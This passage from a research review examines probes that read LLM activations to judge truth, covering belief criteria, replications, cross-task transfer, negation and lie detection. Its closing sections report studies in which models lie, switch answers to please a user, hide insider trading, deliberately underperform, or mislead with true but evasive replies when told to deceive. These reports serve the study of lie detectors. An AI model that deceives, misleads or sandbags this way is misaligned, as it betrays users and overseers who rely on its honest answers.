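The uncle in the example buys shares according to his own forecasts and does not use the reversed ones. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore adopt a condition that Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023, that a pattern of activations represents a property only if the model uses that pattern to do its task. SAPLMA provides no evidence on this point, because Azaria and Mitchell only read the activations and never changed them to see what the model would do.

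Marks and Tegmark did make such changes. They showed LLaMA-2-13B two labelled examples, then asked it whether the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true. They replaced some of its activations with those it had computed for the true statement "The city of Toronto is in Canada". Changing the activations at the end of the statement made "TRUE" more probable relative to "FALSE". The model evidently uses information stored there when asked to judge a statement, but it may not use the same information when it writes ordinary text.

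Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, turned these objections into four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it should mostly be right about statements that the model can be expected to know.
- **Coherence:** it should fit together logically, so that a statement and its negation get opposite verdicts and two wordings of the same claim get the same one.
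- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading it should work across subjects.
- **Use:** the model should rely on it when choosing what to write.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone. Azaria and Mitchell trained SAPLMA for accuracy, and it failed on negations. Contrast-Consistent Search trains for coherence, but its accuracy was only 50% to 57% when Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on pairs of statements and negations. SAPLMA's results on held-out topics are some evidence of uniformity, but Herrmann and Levinstein count the different directions that Marks and Tegmark found for affirmative and negated statements as weak evidence against it.

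Use is the hardest criterion to test, because nobody fully understands how a language model produces text. Herrmann and Levinstein propose changing the model's representation of a claim such as "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain, it was probably relying on that representation. But a model that aimed to deceive would also benefit from true beliefs, so use of a representation does not always lead to better answers.

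This does not commit Levinstein and Herrmann to the view that language models lack beliefs. They reject the argument that a system built to predict the next word can't have beliefs, pointing out that an investor who cares only about profit still needs accurate beliefs about companies. They think experiments will largely have to settle whether language models have beliefs. If no representation in a model meets the four criteria, Herrmann and Levinstein think there would be little point in saying that the model has beliefs.

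## Replication, harder tests and the question of lying, 2025 to 2026

### Repeating the original experiments

In 2025, Servedio and colleagues repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiments using the original code and the released True-False dataset. They trained 20 probes for each layer and got an average accuracy of 82.8% with LLaMA2-7b and 71.1% with OPT-6.7b, within 0.2 percentage points of the original figures. The same layers gave the highest accuracy, and the baselines again did little better than guessing.

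The published figures are therefore reproducible. But a replication on the same statements can't show whether the probes depend on oddities in those statements, so Servedio and colleagues also built two harder tests.

### More plausible false statements

Their first new dataset replaced the randomly chosen falsehoods with ones closer to what the model might write. For each fact, they filled the template with every possible value and measured the language model's perplexity on each version. They kept the fact only if the true version was among the 10% with the lowest perplexity, which they took as a sign that the model knew it. They then picked a false version with a perplexity at most about 10% higher than the true one's. For the element tantalum, whose symbol is Ta, the original dataset gives the false symbol Cs and the new one gives Tm.

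This left about 1,600 statements on five topics for each model. The table shows the percentage accuracy for layer 16 of LLaMA2-7b.

| Topic | Original statements (replication) | New statements, probe trained on original ones | New statements, probe trained on new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 91.7 | 89.4 | 93.0 |
| Inventions | 88.5 | 78.9 | 79.6 |
| Chemical elements | 70.1 | 68.0 | 66.2 |
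| Animals | 78.8 | 58.4 | 63.2 |
| Companies | 86.7 | 77.7 | 82.7 |
| Average | 83.2 | 74.5 | 76.9 |

The random falsehoods had evidently made the task easier, especially for animals, though the new animal figures are uncertain by about nine points either way because they rest on only 116 statements. Accuracy was still far above guessing. The false statements in the new dataset often had lower perplexity than the true ones, so a probe that detected only how surprising a sentence was would have failed. With OPT-6.7b, the best average accuracy was 64.8%.

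### Answers the models gave themselves

The second new dataset consisted of the models' own answers to TriviaQA, a collection of questions from quiz websites. Each model answered every question ten times in a full sentence, with some randomness, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini compared each answer with the correct one. Servedio and colleagues kept only the questions that the model answered correctly about half the time. LLaMA2-7b, for example, wrote both that Guinevere was married to Arthur and that she was married to Lancelot.

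They trained probes on the answers to questions from 13 of the 14 quiz sites and tested them on the remaining site. The best average accuracy was 59.4% for LLaMA2-7b and 58.3% for OPT-6.7b, and tuning the threshold didn't help. Probes trained on the True-False dataset also did poorly on these answers.

Servedio and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly about half the time, because a model that is nearly always wrong probably lacks the fact, while one that is sometimes right has some knowledge of it. But a model that gives two names, such as Arthur and Lancelot, equal probability will also be right about half the time, and its activations may contain no sign of the correct one for any probe to find. The low score may therefore reflect missing knowledge as much as a weak probe. Mistakes by GPT-4o mini would lower the score further, and Servedio and colleagues acknowledge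 that people need to check their datasets more thoroughly.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, used TriviaQA without this filter. They sampled 20 answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B, a newer Meta model, and 55.3% were correct. A linear probe trained only on simple factual statements classified 80.3% of the answers as true, and 64.1% of those were correct. These figures imply that the probe rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones, an accuracy of about 67%.

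That is better than 59%, but the model and the probe were different, and the unfiltered test allows a shortcut. The model gets more of the hard questions wrong, so a probe can do fairly well by detecting that a question is hard. This doesn't help when every question has about as many right answers as wrong ones, so the filtered test is a stricter check of whether the probe can judge the answer itself. The reason for the low accuracy matters less to someone who wants to flag errors, because a probe that misjudges four in ten of these answers is of little use to them.

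### Typos, word order and translation

Patrick Haller and colleagues tested a different kind of change in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They gave ten language models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, statements altered with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order ("Much to learn, you still have") or machine translation into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered version, so a low score can't be explained by training a probe on clean text and testing it on altered text.

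On the original True-False statements, probes of SAPLMA's design reached an AUC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. The AUC fell as typos and changes to punctuation and word order raised the statements' perplexity. Translation lowered it even more, although it didn't measurably raise perplexity. The pattern held for most of the models, but its strength varied widely. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest, was the most affected, while Google's Gemma-3 4B was hardly affected.

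Haller and colleagues conclude that language models learn facts in a shallow way that depends on familiar wording. That may be right, but some of the alterations may also have removed information. A typo can turn one chemical symbol into another, and a machine translation can be wrong. It is clearer that users of probes can't assume a high score on tidy sentences will hold for untidy ones.

The same experiments also asked the model directly whether statements were true. Few-shot prompting had failed with OPT-6.7b in 2023, but with Llama 3.1 8B and six labelled examples in the prompt, the probability of the answer "true" also gave an AUC of at least 0.96 on the original statements. A probe therefore no longer has much advantage over asking a newer model on this dataset, although unfamiliar wording reduced the performance of direct questions more than that of the probes.

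### Whether one probe works across tasks

Azaria and Mitchell's held-out topics all consist of short factual statements. Two papers from June 2025 tested transfer between more varied tasks and came to nearly opposite conclusions.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, had Qwen 2.5 7B answer seven sets of questions, ranging from general knowledge to biology and arithmetic. They trained a linear probe on each set to predict whether the model's answer was correct. Probes transferred well between sets that test recall of general facts, but in most other pairings they did much worse than a probe trained on the target set. Training a probe on six sets together didn't solve this problem for the seventh.

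They also used cosine similarity to compare the directions the probes had learned. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal (perpendicular) ones. Most pairs scored below 0.5, so "orthogonal" in the title overstates the result. Qwen's activations have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that size would almost always score within 0.06 of zero, so even a similarity of 0.3 suggests that the probes have something in common.

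Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple statements, some from the True-False dataset, and tested the probes on question answering with Llama-3.1-8B. The probes did better than chance on TriviaQA and on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. On MMLU they generally had a higher AUC than probes trained on MMLU itself, which counts against the view that each task needs its own probe.

The two groups disagree partly because they used different standards. Bao and colleagues counted any AUC above 0.5 as successful transfer, while Azizian and colleagues compared each probe with one trained on the target task. A probe with an AUC of 0.65 would pass the first test but fail the second if a specialised probe reached 0.85. The training data also differed. Bao and colleagues used clear-cut statements, whereas a model's own answers may be wrong for different reasons in arithmetic than in biology.

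Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried to reconcile the two views in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Linear probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others but failed on two further datasets meant to represent lying, with an AUC of about 0.55. A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a model's activations contain truth directions of varying generality, and that a probe trained on one kind of statement picks up a mixture of these directions.

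They also report that an adjusted cosine similarity predicts how well a probe will transfer with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. The adjustment gives little weight to directions in which the activations barely vary. The adjusted measure equals the correlation between the transferred probe's scores on the test statements and those of a probe trained on those statements. The second probe was nearly always right, so a probe whose scores agreed with it was bound to do well. The finding still shows that ordinary cosine similarity, which Azizian and colleagues relied on, can make two probes look more different than they are in practice.

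Joint training might work because its "general" direction is just a sum of specific ones, a possibility that Ying and colleagues raise themselves. Azizian and colleagues also found that a probe trained on all seven tasks did nearly as well as the specialised ones, but so did a probe made by adding the seven specialised probes together. When Ying and colleagues added directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, most of the specific ones slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones, and the general one slightly reduced it. Either way, both papers suggest that a developer needs training examples of every kind of falsehood the probe is supposed to catch.

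Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that transfer also depends on how much work a statement takes to check. They used only statements about the locations of cities and made them progressively harder. With Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on statements about a single city transferred well to negated statements and to pairs of facts. Transfer was weaker between counting statements, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about whether the count was right, but the probe trained on simpler statements hadn't learned to find it. The harder statements were also longer, which may account for some of the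 drop.

### New evidence on negation

These papers also explain differently why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on negated statements. Bao and colleagues attribute the failure to the language models. When they trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions, the AUC exceeded 0.5 on all six topics with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct but on none with Llama-2-7B. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* attributes the failure to the trained probes, because new probes trained on negated statements did as well as those trained on the originals.

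The two results are compatible. If a weaker model has separate truth directions for affirmative and negated statements, a probe trained on either kind can find the direction for that kind but will fail on the other.

Poulis and colleagues found that the result also depends on the layer. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on affirmative statements had an AUC near 0 on negated ones, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. From the middle layers on, the probes ranked negated statements correctly. Bürger and colleagues found their two truth directions in layer 12, between these ranges, so those directions may belong to a temporary stage in the model's processing. This doesn't directly explain the original failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann used the last few layers of LLaMA 30b, where one would expect no reversal from these findings. But LLaMA 30b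 is an older model and may never reach the stage at which probes rank negated statements correctly.

### A false statement is not always a lie

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, but Azaria and Mitchell's labels record only whether a statement is false. In their main experiment, the language models read sentences that a program had assembled, so they weren't asserting anything. OPT-6.7b did write the 245 statements in the smaller experiment, but most of the false ones may have been ordinary errors, since there is no evidence that the model had the right information when it wrote them.

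To test a lie detector, researchers need independent evidence of what the model believes. Ying and colleagues tried to get this by asking Llama-3.3-70B the same science and mathematics questions twice. The second time, the prompt included a made-up user with relevant qualifications, such as a PhD in mathematics, who favoured a particular answer. They counted it as a lie when the model dropped its first answer and agreed with the user. For comparison, they used cases in which the same user favoured a different answer to the same question and the model kept its first answer.

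Probes trained on true and false statements were close to useless on these replies. Probes trained on the replies themselves had an AUC above 0.95, so the activations did differ. But a model that changes its answer hasn't necessarily lied. The opinion of someone with a PhD is evidence, and the model may have been unsure to begin with. If the user's opinion changed the model's estimate of the answer, a probe for truth should not have flagged the reply.

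Ying and colleagues' other test of lying reused Azaria and Mitchell's statements after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". They counted the true statements as lies, because the user expects false ones. This is an odd use of "lie", since a true statement made by someone who knows it is true isn't a lie. A probe that tracked literal truth would have ranked these statements backwards and had an AUC near 0. The probes' actual AUC was about 0.55, which suggests that the instruction disrupted whatever they had learned to detect.

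The probes did better on most of the existing deception tests that Ying and colleagues tried, in which a model hides insider trading, deliberately underperforms or lies in a role-play. By contrast, Jayabahu's probes, which were trained only on honest conversations, had failed on false answers.

A speaker can also deceive without saying anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, recalls the American court case of Bronston, who had once held personal accounts in Swiss banks. When an examiner asked about them, he replied that his company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. The reply was true, but it suggested that he had never held one himself.

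Berger turned 97 statements from the True-False dataset into questions, each with an honest reply, a false one and a misleading one that was not false. For a question about what a hippopotamus eats, for example, the misleading reply was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. When he told three language models to deceive without lying and gave them two examples, Gemma-2-9b chose the misleading reply 74 times, Llama-3.1-8B 67 times and Mistral-7B 22 times.

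He then trained linear probes on the rest of the dataset and had the models read all three replies to each question. In one version, the models read only the statements or replies. In the other, a question preceded each one in both training and testing. The table shows the percentage of replies that the probes flagged as false.

| Model | Probe trained on | False replies | Misleading replies | Honest replies |
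|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Statements alone | 83.5 | 53.6 | 22.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Questions and answers | 83.5 | 74.2 | 7.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Statements alone | 79.4 | 56.7 | 27.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Questions and answers | 64.9 | 82.5 | 18.6 |
| Gemma-2-9b | Statements alone | 83.5 | 47.4 | 17.5 |
| Gemma-2-9b | Questions and answers | 80.4 | 63.9 | 5.2 |

Berger concludes that a lie detector trained on the 2023 dataset would miss much deception, and that training on dialogues helps. The first conclusion is safe, because even a perfect detector of false statements would flag none of the misleading replies, which aren't false. More surprisingly, the probes trained on statements alone flagged about half of them. The unfamiliar phrasing may explain this, since Berger wrote these replies by hand and most training statements come from templates.

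The improvement from dialogues is also hard to interpret. Many of the misleading replies don't answer the question, and a probe could flag them for that reason without detecting deception. The models were only reading the replies in this part of the experiment, so the results don't show how the probes would have scored a model that was deceiving someone.
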